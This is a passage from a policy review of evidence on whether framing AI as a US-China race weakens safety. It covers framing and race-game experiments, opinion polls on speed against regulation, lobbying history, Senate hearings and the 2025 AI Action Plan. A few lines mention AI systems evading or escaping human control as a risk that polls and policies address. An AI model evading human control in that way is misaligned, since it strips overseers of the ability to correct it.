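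Zhang and Dafoe suggested that news stories about China catching up could be responsible, but they didn't test such a story, so the cause remains a guess. If they were right, race talk would be shrinking the perceived lead, and in the enmity model a smaller perceived lead makes the leader take more risk. They called for experiments that give people accurate information about both countries' abilities. Such an experiment would come closer to testing the belief route than anything in the 2018 survey, at least for beliefs about who is ahead.

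### Emails to state legislators

For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. Each office received one of six emails, which contained a story, expert information or, for the control group, only background on the think tank. The emails also presented AI as either a matter of technological competition or an ethical issue. One story described growing competition between the United States and China. Another described Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*).

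Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by clicks on further material and by webinar registrations and attendance. Stories increased engagement by 34 per cent over the control emails, and expert information increased it by 28 per cent. These are relative increases, not percentage points. The competition emails did no better than the ethical ones in either party.

If mentioning a contest with China kept legislators from reading about other concerns, the emails about competition should have drawn the most clicks. They didn't, which is evidence against a simple version of the crowding-out claim. But a click shows only that someone was interested enough to look. A legislator who opened the story about China might have come away either more worried about AI's risks or less worried. The experiment tests attention, which comes before any of the three routes.

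State legislators are also a fairly receptive audience for the ethical emails because they deal with policing and consumer protection far more than with military rivalry. Competition with China might attract more interest in Congress. The offices that responded most belonged to better-resourced legislatures and to states with less experience of AI policy, so the audience mattered. A single email from a non-partisan organisation is also weak exposure compared with years of speeches by a president and party leaders.

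### A race for money

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (July 2026) paid people to race each other and recorded how often participants cut corners on safety. The experiment tests the pressures in a race, not the language used to describe one. The instructions cast the participants as rival companies seeking "technological supremacy" and mentioned no countries.

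Of the 471 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, 340 finished. The main analysis covers 338 of them, with an average age of about 28. Roughly 44 per cent were South African and 11 per cent Polish. Everyone who finished received £2 plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended on their choices.

Participants played in pairs. In every round, each player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe development also paid more in that round. A race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

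The winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game. A winner who chose unsafe development in half the rounds of the 60 per cent version had a 30 per cent risk of a setback.

A race of nine rounds, the average length under these rules, shows how strong the temptation was. Two players who are always safe will tie and earn 59 units each: 9 from the rounds and 50 from the prize. If one of them chooses unsafe development just once, that player wins by half a step and earns 110.4 units. Even in the 90 per cent version, one unsafe round in nine brings only a 10 per cent risk, so the expected earnings are about 99. If both players are always unsafe, they tie again, and their expected earnings depend heavily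 on the version:

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 |

In the 10 per cent version, players do slightly better when both are reckless than when both are cautious, so a high rate of unsafe choices there could simply be sensible play. In the other two versions, both players lose badly if neither is cautious.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main questions. They expected people to make fewer unsafe choices when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but about 56 per cent of choices were unsafe in both versions. They also tested whether people who liked risk, as measured by a choice among gambles before the race, would choose unsafe development more often, and found that this preference did not predict their choices.

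The researchers added the 10 per cent version after seeing that people did not behave as their original model predicted. In that version the unsafe share rose to 64 per cent, and the difference from each of the other versions was statistically significant in a simple comparison. This is the experiment's main treatment effect, but it is less certain than the simple comparison suggests, because the three versions ran in different months and with different mixes of people. In the 10 per cent version, 69 per cent of the players were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent version. The difference in the unsafe share was no longer significant in a regression that accounted for nationality, age, sex, attitude to risk and the influence of paired players on each other.

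The findings about rivalry all come from exploratory analysis, which the researchers chose after their planned tests had failed. The clearest finding is that players tended to follow their opponent. When the opponent had just chosen unsafe development, the odds that a player would do so next were about 2.4 times as high in one regression and 1.8 times as high in a more detailed one. In the regression that Fernández Domingos and Han had planned for their question about risk preferences, the link was weaker and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). Players whose first choice was unsafe also tended to make more unsafe choices later.

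The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. On average, players who were behind chose unsafe development more often and players who were ahead chose it less often, but this depended on the previous round. In the detailed regression, the pattern appeared when both players had just chosen safely, but it was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out each player's first choice. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimate was reversed, with more unsafe choices by players who were further ahead.

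Copying an opponent's unsafe choice is hard to distinguish from trying to catch up, partly because unsafe choices are how players get ahead. Winners made more of them than losers, and an opponent's unsafe choice tends to put the other player behind. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that these associations don't establish how a choice in one round affects the next.

To explain the behaviour, they built a model of a population in which each player follows one of four strategies:

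- *Always Safe* never takes the risk.
- *Always Unsafe* takes it in every round.
- *Conditionally Safe* starts safe and then copies the opponent's last choice.
- *Conditionally Antisocial Safe* starts unsafe and then copies the opponent's last choice.

The last two strategies, Conditionally Safe and Conditionally Antisocial Safe, differ only in their first move, but that can determine how the whole race is played. Two Conditionally Safe players stay safe throughout, while two Conditionally Antisocial Safe players take risks in every round, even though each would have played safe if the other had. If one of each meet, one plays safe while the other takes a risk, and they switch every round. This resembles Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. A public announcement that a country is racing could have the same effect as an unsafe first move, though no one in the experiment made announcements.

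Players in the model sometimes switch strategy at random and otherwise tend to imitate those who earn more. If a player using strategy B compares earnings with one using strategy A, the chance of switching to A is 1/(1 + e^(−β(*f*_A − *f*_B))), where *f* is a strategy's expected earnings and β measures how strongly earnings affect the choice. At high β, Always Unsafe does best when the maximum risk is 10 per cent, Conditionally Antisocial Safe when it is 60 per cent and Conditionally Safe when it is 90 per cent.

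The version of the model that fits the participants has a β of only 0.01. At that level, a player who could earn 50 units more by switching does so 62 per cent of the time, not much above chance. The model reproduces the overall pattern of more unsafe choices in the 10 per cent version, but the researchers built it after seeing the data and chose settings that fitted. It also can't directly explain why falling behind would make people less careful, because none of its four strategies depends on who is ahead.

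The experiment is still useful evidence about the decision route. The screen showed players their current risk in every round, so they had no need to guess the danger or persuade themselves it was small. Many took the risk anyway, because the rewards favoured it. A government or company could likewise see AI's dangers accurately and still accept them in order to win.

How much of this was due to competition is unclear, because every player had a rival and no comparison group earned the same rewards without racing. A setback also cost the winner some money but left the other player unharmed, whereas a disaster in the enmity model ruins everyone. People may be more careful with other people's lives than with a £2 prize, or less careful when others bear most of the harm. The experiment did not specifically recruit laboratory staff or officials. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for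 limits on advanced AI, funded part of the work.

With a small change, this experiment could test the effect of framing. The researchers could keep the payoffs the same but tell half the pairs that they represent the United States and China, or that their team's honour is at stake. Any difference in safety between the two groups would then come from the framing.

### Playing at governments

In the role-playing game "Intelligence Rising", people act as governments and AI companies during the development of very powerful AI. Unlike the laboratory race, the game includes countries. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on the observations of people who ran the game over several years. They had no control group and did not compare players who heard race rhetoric with players who didn't, so their observations can suggest how a race might unfold but can't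 isolate the effect of the framing.

Players in the role of the Chinese government tended to make aligned AI a priority. They took safety at least as seriously as players representing the United States, and the most irresponsible players were usually those running AI companies. Therefore, when China won, the players had often reduced the risks from AI as far as they could. These results conflict with a common assumption in arguments for American victory, that the American side would be more careful. However, they are poor evidence of how Beijing would act, because they depend on how the players imagined Chinese officials would behave.

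Strong safety efforts often failed near the end of a game. A country that was behind would start a conflict to stop its rival from locking in its power and values, however carefully the rival had built its AI. The players acted on something like high enmity, which led to war instead of the weaker safety precautions that the formal model predicts. Katzke and Futerman warn of the same danger, that a rival might attack before a superintelligence project is finished. Because no one dies in a game, players may start a war more readily than a real government would.

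The facilitators, who live in Britain and the United States and describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values, also became more accepting over the years of the idea that China might win. In the enmity model, this is a fall in enmity. They were most accepting when an agreement protected the autonomy of Western countries, and they considered such a defeat far better than a global catastrophe. Watching dozens of imaginary races go wrong might have the same effect on other people, but people who choose to run such games are unusual, and the facilitators' views may have shifted for other reasons.

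## What opinion surveys find

Opinion surveys can show how much Americans agree with race framing after years of hearing that their country must beat China. Most surveys can't isolate the framing's effect as an experiment can, because they ask everyone the same questions. Most Americans think it matters whether the United States leads in AI. But when a question makes them choose between speed and safety, safety nearly always gets more support.

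### How much Americans want to lead

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports on a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 adults from its American Life Panel. On a scale from 0 to 10, respondents rated the importance of American world leadership in AI. Thirty-seven per cent answered 10 and 72 per cent answered 6 or above, and the answers average about 7.3. Concern about China becoming the leader was almost identical, with 38 per cent at 10 and 72 per cent at 6 or above.

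RAND concluded that the public sees AI as a contest the country must win. The survey answers don't fully support that conclusion, because respondents could rate leadership highly without giving anything up for it.

The survey also provides some evidence on whether these ratings reflect views of China or of AI itself. People who said they knew more about AI rated American leadership as more important, after adjustment for sex, education and age, but were no more or less worried about China leading. RAND infers that many people want America to lead because they see opportunities in AI, and that worry about a Chinese lead comes from broader views of China. This is plausible, but it infers motives from a correlation. People who care about American technology may also follow AI more closely.

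The public appeared less keen when asked a differently worded question. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults that June and found that 43 per cent considered American leadership in AI extremely or very important, 34 per cent somewhat important, and 22 per cent not too or not at all important. Fifty-four per cent of Republicans gave one of the top two answers, compared with 34 per cent of Democrats. The age gap was wider, with 56 per cent of people aged 65 and over giving one of those answers, compared with 26 per cent of those under 30.

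Pew Research Center found that 36 per cent of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI, compared with 12 per cent who thought the United States was. A third weren't sure. Zhang and Dafoe had found a much smaller margin in China's favour in 2018, using a different question. In the enmity model, such a belief matters only if the people who choose the precautions hold it.

### When people have to choose

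*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, describes a survey on AI leadership and safety that Gallup ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt. Seventy-nine per cent of adults said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Eighty per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Support for the rules was 88 per cent among Democrats and 79 per cent among both Republicans and independents.

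If everyone answered both questions, at least 59 per cent of respondents must have wanted both the lead and the rules. The two sets of findings are therefore compatible. Ratings show how much people value the lead on its own, while a forced choice shows whether they would give up the lead or the rules first.

Gallup asked about slower development but did not mention China. The polling firm Change Research did, in a survey of 2,702 registered voters on 3–7 April 2026. A majority preferred stricter rules even if that meant potentially giving up the lead to China, according to *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* by Swartz, the firm's head of product. More Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it, though Republicans were more opposed than Democrats or independents. Swartz paraphrases the question and gives no percentages, so the result is hard to compare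 with others.

In a March 2025 survey by Change Research, majorities in every party group preferred stricter AI rules even if American companies became less competitive. Most voters in that survey also wanted the United States to keep its lead and slow China's progress. In February 2026, the firm asked 1,741 voters how AI would change people's lives, and more expected a change for the worse than for the better. It did not ask what they would trade for safety.

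A poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations, supports the same conclusion. In *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, Jones (2026) reported for Semafor in March 2026 that AI guardrails and copyright protection were more popular than the view that America should lead China in technology. This is weaker evidence because the questions appear to have been separate, so the same person could have said yes to all of them, and because the campaign represents people whose work AI threatens.

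### How wording moves the answer

In late June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which advocates a more cautious path for AI, polled 1,040 Americans. TIME reported that 75 per cent of Democrats and 75 per cent of Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to "moving forward on AI as fast as possible" in order to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so caution was also presented as patriotic.

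Napolitan News Service (2026) reversed this advantage in a poll of 1,000 registered voters on 9–10 March. It asked whether the bigger risk was limited regulation of the companies developing AI, or strict rules "that might allow countries like China to become the world leader". Forty-three per cent chose limited regulation, 33 per cent chose strict regulation and 23 per cent weren't sure. Napolitan News Service reported separately that 48 per cent of Republicans and 42 per cent of Democrats saw limited regulation as the bigger risk.

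Respondents favored caution in both polls, but by very different margins. Differences in wording probably explain some of the gap, though the polls also had different samples and took place almost two years apart.

A May 2024 survey avoids that problem because the same 2,000 registered voters answered the same question twice. America's New Majority Project, working with Gingrich360, the company of former Republican House Speaker Newt Gingrich, presents the results in *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024). Voters first said whether they preferred policies that let Americans develop AI "as quickly as possible" or policies that limit its development. Sixty-six per cent chose limits and 19 per cent chose speed.

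Respondents were then told that slowing down could make China and its Communist Party the world leader in AI, and asked which was the greater risk to Americans. Forty-three per cent chose Chinese leadership and 36 per cent chose rapid development at home. Seventy-four per cent had no trust at all in the Chinese Communist Party to comply with international limits on AI. When the original question was repeated, support for limits had fallen to 50 per cent and support for speed had risen to 33 per cent. Support for limits fell by similar amounts among Republicans (from 66 to 50 per cent) and Democrats (from 64 to 50 per cent).

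This result is the clearest sign in the polls that talk of China can change public opinion. It may also explain why the patriotic message in Zhang and Dafoe's experiment had so little additional effect. Their control group had already read about an arms race, while these voters gave their first answer before the survey mentioned China. But the survey had no comparison group that answered twice without the China questions, so some people may have changed their answer because repeating a question hints that they should reconsider. Nobody checked whether the change lasted a week.

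America's New Majority Project, which sponsored the survey, advised readers that the threat of China "can soften support for restrictions", but acknowledged that rapid development was still a minority position.

The table also includes a December 2025 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

| Poll | How China enters the question | Caution | Speed or lead | Not sure |
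|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Not mentioned | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Balara | Speed keeps the US ahead of countries like China | about 80% | about 20% | – |
| America's New Majority Project, first answer | Not mentioned | 66% | 19% | 15% |
| America's New Majority Project, second answer | Earlier questions warn about China | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| Napolitan News Service | Strict rules might let countries like China lead | 43% | 33% | 23% |

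Mentioning China doesn't always shrink the majority for caution. The Fox News poll question included China as a reason for speed but no drawback to the careful approach. The margin was narrowest where the question presented a Chinese lead as a possible result of regulation.

Support for regulation also varies with wording when questions don't mention China. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) tested eight wordings on 1,007 likely voters in June, and support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 per cent. The highest figure came from a question that made regulation hard to oppose, because the choice was between no regulation and mandatory standards described as preventing AI from helping to make bioweapons or evading human control.

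None of these questions specified how large a lead the country would lose or how much danger the rules would remove. Someone who imagines a delay of a few months can easily choose safety, but might answer differently if they expected their country to remain in second place permanently.

### Safety against innovation

A question with two options also forces people to treat safety and speed as opposites. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, instead used a conjoint experiment. They showed people pairs of invented policies and varied the policies' features at random to separate the effect of each. The experiment ran in seven countries in December 2025 with 14,239 people, including 2,012 in the United States. Each policy aimed to strengthen either safety or innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally.

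Across the seven countries, people chose safety policies 12 percentage points more often than innovation policies. That was about four times the effect of either of the other features. In about 43 per cent of pairs, both policies had the same aim, which lowers the 12-point figure. When the aims differed, people chose the safety policy roughly 60 per cent of the time. The preference is clear but weaker than the Gallup result suggests. The American preference for safety was among the three strongest.

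Safety had a similar advantage when the policies concerned AI in warfare, even though the introduction to those questions listed battlefield advantage among AI's benefits. People still favoured safety when other parts of a policy changed, but none of the policy features mentioned China or the loss of a lead, so the experiment does not show that Americans would accept second place in exchange for safety.

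Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, Chinese respondents preferred national ones, and people in the other five countries preferred international ones. A Fox News poll in May 2026 also found American voters split 51 to 49 on coordinating AI regulation with other countries. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, while six in ten Republicans preferred to act alone. The public therefore supports safety rules much more firmly than it supports making them jointly with other countries.

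### The pace of AI in autumn 2026

AP-NORC polled 2,140 adults in September 2026, the month Trump rejected calls for a slowdown. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast in the United States and 8 per cent said too slowly. Seventy-six per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans said "too fast".

The poll also asked how important several aims should be in the government's approach to AI. About eight in ten adults said that keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Respondents didn't have to choose between these aims, so the lower score for competition doesn't come from a slanted trade-off question. Republicans cared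 more than Democrats about competing with China, but the two groups gave similar answers on human control.

Republican concern may have weakened during the year. In a YouGov (2026) poll that ended on 1 June, 66 per cent of Republicans had said AI was advancing too quickly. Trump's opposition to a slowdown could have changed some of their minds, but this is only a possibility because the polls used different samples and wording.

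### Strength of feeling, votes and officials

A large majority can hold an opinion weakly. In a December 2025 poll by Fox News (2025), 63 per cent of voters were extremely or very concerned about AI, which ranked eighth of ten worries. Inflation ranked first, at 90 per cent. Someone can sincerely support stricter AI rules when an interviewer asks and still not think about the issue again before an election.

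Polls that ask directly about elections don't settle how much voters care about AI. Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports that 81 per cent of voters considered it essential or important for the 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. This is easy to say, and the question didn't ask voters to weigh AI against prices or healthcare. Voters who do care may also not know whom to support. Labow reports that 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither.

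We can also learn very little about officials from these surveys. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others. Many officials fit that description, but most people who fit it aren't officials, and none of the respondents had to answer for the consequences of a policy.

### Why the public and officials might differ

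The gap between public answers and official language is evidence against the strong claim that race framing has persuaded Americans to put winning before safety. In the Gallup survey, 85 per cent agreed that a global competition for the most advanced AI was already under way, but most still wanted to keep the rules.

The framing may still have reduced public support for caution, and the 16-point fall in the 2024 survey makes this plausible. One poll can't settle the question, because almost every American adult has heard some talk of competition with China.

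The framing could also influence officials even if it doesn't influence voters. A legislator may fear that colleagues, donors or campaign opponents will blame them for losing to China, even if most constituents want stricter rules. If those constituents rarely base their votes on AI, the legislator risks little by disappointing them. But officials may have other reasons to resist regulation, including intelligence about China that the public hasn't seen, so their disagreement with voters doesn't show that the framing influenced them.

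The polls weaken the argument that politicians put the race first in official language because voters demand it. Republicans are the voters most likely to call American leadership important, but even they preferred keeping the safety rules by a wide margin in the Gallup survey.

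## What studies of American lobbying, hearings and plans find

Polls give little sign that voters asked for the language of an AI race. Technology companies, investors and security officials did more to spread it, according to *When the Chips Are Down* (2026) by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. Lu made much of the same argument in an article for Transformer. Lu's account starts in 2017 and draws on newspaper advertisements, white papers, congressional testimony and submissions to the government.

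A history of this kind shows who used the framing and what they wanted, but not how often the same people used other arguments or whether officials would have decided differently without it. The researchers are also connected to their subject through a funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). It is the main funder of Transformer, which Hashim edits, and it supports the journalism centre where Lu works. It also funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), both of which appear in the article among the groups that shaped Biden's China policy, and once gave OpenAI $30 million. Transformer discloses these links.

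### Who promoted the race

In the first few years, technology companies mostly cited China to argue against regulation, and defence companies cited it to argue for spending. Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law article about AI and national security, reports that his notes for the hearing included a similar warning about breaking up Facebook.

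Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House panel that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and the software company Palantir, which gave similar warnings, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. AI was improving quickly in those years, so the request might have grown even without such warnings.

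Under Biden, some of the framing's most important supporters were people worried about AI itself. Transformer cites reporting by WIRED that traced the 2022 export controls to a few officials who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. One was Jason Matheny, who had earlier studied risks to human survival at Oxford. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how an early interest in preventing anyone from misusing advanced AI became a focus on misuse by China. If that account is right, the race framing changed whose AI these officials feared but did not make them think AI was safe.

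The companies and investors closest to the White House changed with the Trump administration. The day after the inauguration, Wang bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Several of Trump's technology appointees had worked for or invested in the companies that stood to gain. David Sacks had invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI, and Michael Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI.

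Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that more than a quarter of federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025. Leading the Future, a political fund started by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised over $100 million and opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Andreessen Horowitz had also paid for a website with the same warning about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. WIRED reported that a group backed by technology figures had paid influencers to present China as a technological threat, according to Semafor's *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (May 2026).

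### One race, opposite chip policies

The Biden administration used the AI race to justify withholding chips, and the Trump administration used it to justify exporting them. In July 2025, Trump officials agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip in China. Phenomenal World (2025) describes the change as a shift from guarding the American advantage in chips to exploiting it abroad.

The two policies follow from different ideas about what winning means. If a short lead in AGI would bring lasting dominance, every advanced chip sold to China is dangerous. But Trump's adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". If he is right, the contest looks more like a fight for market share, and the United States has reason to keep selling chips to Chinese companies that depend on them.

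| Who | How America wins | Chip policy |
|---|---|---|
| Biden administration | China doesn't reach AGI first | Restrict sales to China |
| Anthropic | Democracies build powerful AI first | Tighten the restrictions |
| David Sacks | The world runs on American technology | Sell more widely |
| Nvidia | America shares its technology with the world | Loosen the restrictions |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | Other countries build on American AI | Lift limits for friendly countries but keep China out |

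Whether restrictions slow China down is also disputed. According to Phenomenal World, they were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. People who agree that the United States must win can therefore disagree about the most important policy for winning.

Each company's position in the table also suits its business. Nvidia sells chips, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to AI models that compete with Chinese ones. These interests could explain why the companies drew different conclusions from the same race, though the companies could also have reached those conclusions honestly.

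Race framing doesn't always come with deregulation either. Biden restricted China's access to chips and issued an executive order that placed safety requirements on American developers. In his farewell address, which Abiri quotes, he said America must lead the world in AI and warned of new threats "unless safeguards are in place".

### Six Senate hearings

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied how witnesses and senators talked about AI at six "Oversight of AI" hearings in 2023 and 2024. The Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held the hearings. The recordings total 15 hours. Leach gives the number of witnesses as 21 in one place and 16 in another, and counts ten as industry representatives.

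Leach grouped passages of one to six lines into broad themes, looking for assumptions that favoured the industry. Three came up repeatedly:

- AI will bring enormous benefits.
- Its development is inevitable.
- American companies are building technology that promotes the country's culture, values and interests.

Leach calls the last belief "AI nationalism", a term the investor Ian Hogarth used in 2018 for AI's effect on rivalry between countries. Leach uses it more broadly, to include any suggestion that AI development expresses American ideals. In one example, the chief executive of an AI company contrasted China's "state-driven" regulation with America's "market-driven" approach and warned senators against copying China. In another, Senator Chris Coons said China wanted AI to reinforce the values of its Communist Party and asked how the United States could promote AI that strengthens open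 societies and democracy.

Leach argues that this language "works to foreclose opportunities for critique" by linking AI to innovation, business and democracy. This is plausible, since a senator who wants strict licensing would first have to explain why it isn't a Chinese-style policy. But the study gives representative quotations without counting how often the themes appeared, and it doesn't track whether patriotic objections stopped any proposal.

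Some of its evidence points the other way. Witnesses included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had both signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. The last hearing included former insiders such as Helen Toner, who had sat on OpenAI's board. Even the executive who warned against the Chinese approach said that "something needs to be done". Nvidia's William Dally told senators to balance concerns about national security and the abuse of AI against the need to preserve America's lead. He was openly weighing a risk against another aim, which is the decision route.

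In the study's clearest dismissal of caution, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared AI to a gold rush. Leach treats this as an argument from inevitability, and it has little to do with patriotism. Abiri quotes a better example of the loyalty argument from written testimony for the same hearing, in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that a pause would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". The two arguments support each other, since believing that China will build the technology anyway is one reason to think a pause is hopeless.

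Leach focuses mainly on present harms, such as discrimination and data centres' energy use, and treats much of the talk about AGI as hype. Safety advocates who fear a loss of control would disagree with much of this, though they may share Leach's complaint that national pride narrows the debate.

### Where three documents put safety

The US-China Commission's 2024 recommendation of a Manhattan Project for AGI is the most direct use of the race framing in any official American text. The Commission asked Congress to give AI, cloud and data-centre companies multi-year contracts and the project the Pentagon's highest priority for supplies. It described AGI as surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task, but its recommendation included no mention of danger from building such a system and no request for safety work. Congress created the Commission to monitor security risks in the relationship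 with China, which partly explains its narrow focus on that country.

OpenAI (2025) said more about safety in the AI Action Plan proposals it sent the government that March. The proposals opened with "a Chinese Communist Party (CCP) determined to overtake us by 2030". Transformer found more than 30 mentions of China, with at least one in every policy proposal. That count must include other names for the country and its rulers, because the first eight pages use "China" three times, "PRC" (People's Republic of China) 12 times and "CCP" 11 times.

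OpenAI used rivalry with China to support different requests, including freedom to train AI on copyrighted material, faster construction of data centres and relief from state AI laws. It argued that state laws were easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. It counted 781 state AI-related bills that year and wanted Congress to override those on the security of the most advanced models, naming SB 1047.

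In return, companies would work with the government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". Federal agencies would help to test models and develop standards for protecting them, and would share classified intelligence about threats such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI thus accepted that advanced models could be dangerous, but its examples were national security threats and did not include a system escaping human control. It also used safety as an argument against Chinese competition, saying that DeepSeek's models more readily explained how to commit identity fraud and other crimes.

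OpenAI was also responding to a request for comments that already used this framing. On the website of the federal research office NITRD, the government asked for ideas to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and to avoid unnecessary burdens on companies, so almost any respondent had reason to mention dominance. The submission is therefore good evidence of what OpenAI thought would persuade the White House, and weaker evidence of what its executives talked about in private.

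Other companies answered the same request differently. Google complained, in a passage Abiri quotes, that policymakers had "paid disproportionate attention to the risks", which comes close to saying that safety should rank lower. Anthropic also endorsed American dominance and wanted fewer barriers to rapid deployment. But it used the race to argue for examining AI more closely, asking the government to develop the ability to "rapidly assess any powerful AI system".

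The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) in July under the heading "Winning the Race". It opens with a quotation from Trump that calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. In the introduction, Kratsios, Sacks and Secretary of State Marco Rubio call the plan a "roadmap to victory". Ford's (2025) summary for Lawfare, *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, lists its three parts as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Removing regulatory barriers comes near the start of the plan.

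The plan still includes safety measures. The part on innovation recommends research into how AI systems work and how to control them, partly because the armed forces can't rely on unpredictable systems. The final part calls for the government to evaluate the most advanced models for national security risks and to invest in protection against biological threats. The plan doesn't require companies to pass a safety test before releasing a model. It treats safety mostly as a way to make AI useful and to defend the country, so it gives little help when safety would require slower development.

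The plan's opening may also have affected debate in China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. One Chinese participant there said the line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but it is a rare first-hand report of the speech route.

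### What the argument for deregulation needs

Abiri calls the policy behind much of this language the "Regulation Sacrifice", which holds that each extra month of speed does more for national security than any safety rule could. This is Abiri's wording, and the politicians and companies in the article usually make a softer claim. In May 2025, Sam Altman told senators that he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Abiri's version is useful because it makes the policy's assumptions clear. Dropping safety rules to win a race makes sense only if the rules were slowing the country down, the country can keep the lead it gains, and the lead is worth more than the dangers of building AI carelessly.

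On the first assumption, Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index. In a ranking based on users' preferences, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. Better algorithms, open publication and the movement of researchers between companies help followers catch up. This is strong evidence against expecting a lead in ordinary AI products to last for years, but much weaker evidence against people who expect AI to start improving itself, because they think a lead of a few months could be enough. A small lead also makes the leader more likely to lose first place if it delays.

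The evidence on the burden of regulation is more mixed than Abiri suggests. Britain's financial regulator let new companies test products under supervision, and the average time to authorisation fell by 40 per cent. The median review time for new drugs in the United States fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after reforms. These cases show that governments can regulate faster, but a ten-month review would still be a long wait for an AI company. Abiri also presents a survey of institutional investors as early evidence about AI rules, although the survey was about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies.

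One of Abiri's examples counts against the claim that safety rules cause little delay. To show that China also regulates AI, Abiri mentions that the Chinese company Baidu held back its chatbot for about six months during a mandatory security assessment. Abiri concedes that badly designed rules can do harm and argues that the design of regulation matters more than the amount.

The last assumption is the hardest to check. Abiri argues that rapid, lightly regulated development spreads the means for cyberattacks and biological weapons to everyone, including America's enemies. Whether this outweighs the benefits of a temporary lead depends on how much a particular rule would reduce the danger. Abiri teaches at Peking University's School of Transnational Law and is affiliated with Yale and Singapore Management University. The argument can be judged separately from these affiliations because it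 rests mainly on public sources.

### Rivalry as a clash of civilisations

Some American talk of an AI race makes claims about Chinese culture and people as well as the Chinese government. In *Yellow Techno-Peril*, McInerney (2024) examined American coverage of the AI race in 2022 and 2023. McInerney set daily news alerts for phrases such as "AI arms race" and "China US AI competition", then chose relevant articles for close reading. McInerney was then a fellow of the AI Now Institute, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, and the German foundation Stiftung Mercator funded the work.

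McInerney found writers and officials describing the race as a contest between civilisations. One commentator traced China's advantage in AI to Confucius and the supposed "docility" of its citizens. A US Air Force general, Richard Moore, suggested in 2023 that American military AI would be more ethical because "our society is a Judeo-Christian society". In McInerney's view, this language makes the American side seem so righteous that its AI needs no outside criticism. It also draws on the older Western fear of an invading East known as the "Yellow Peril", and on American alarm about Japanese technology in the 1980s.

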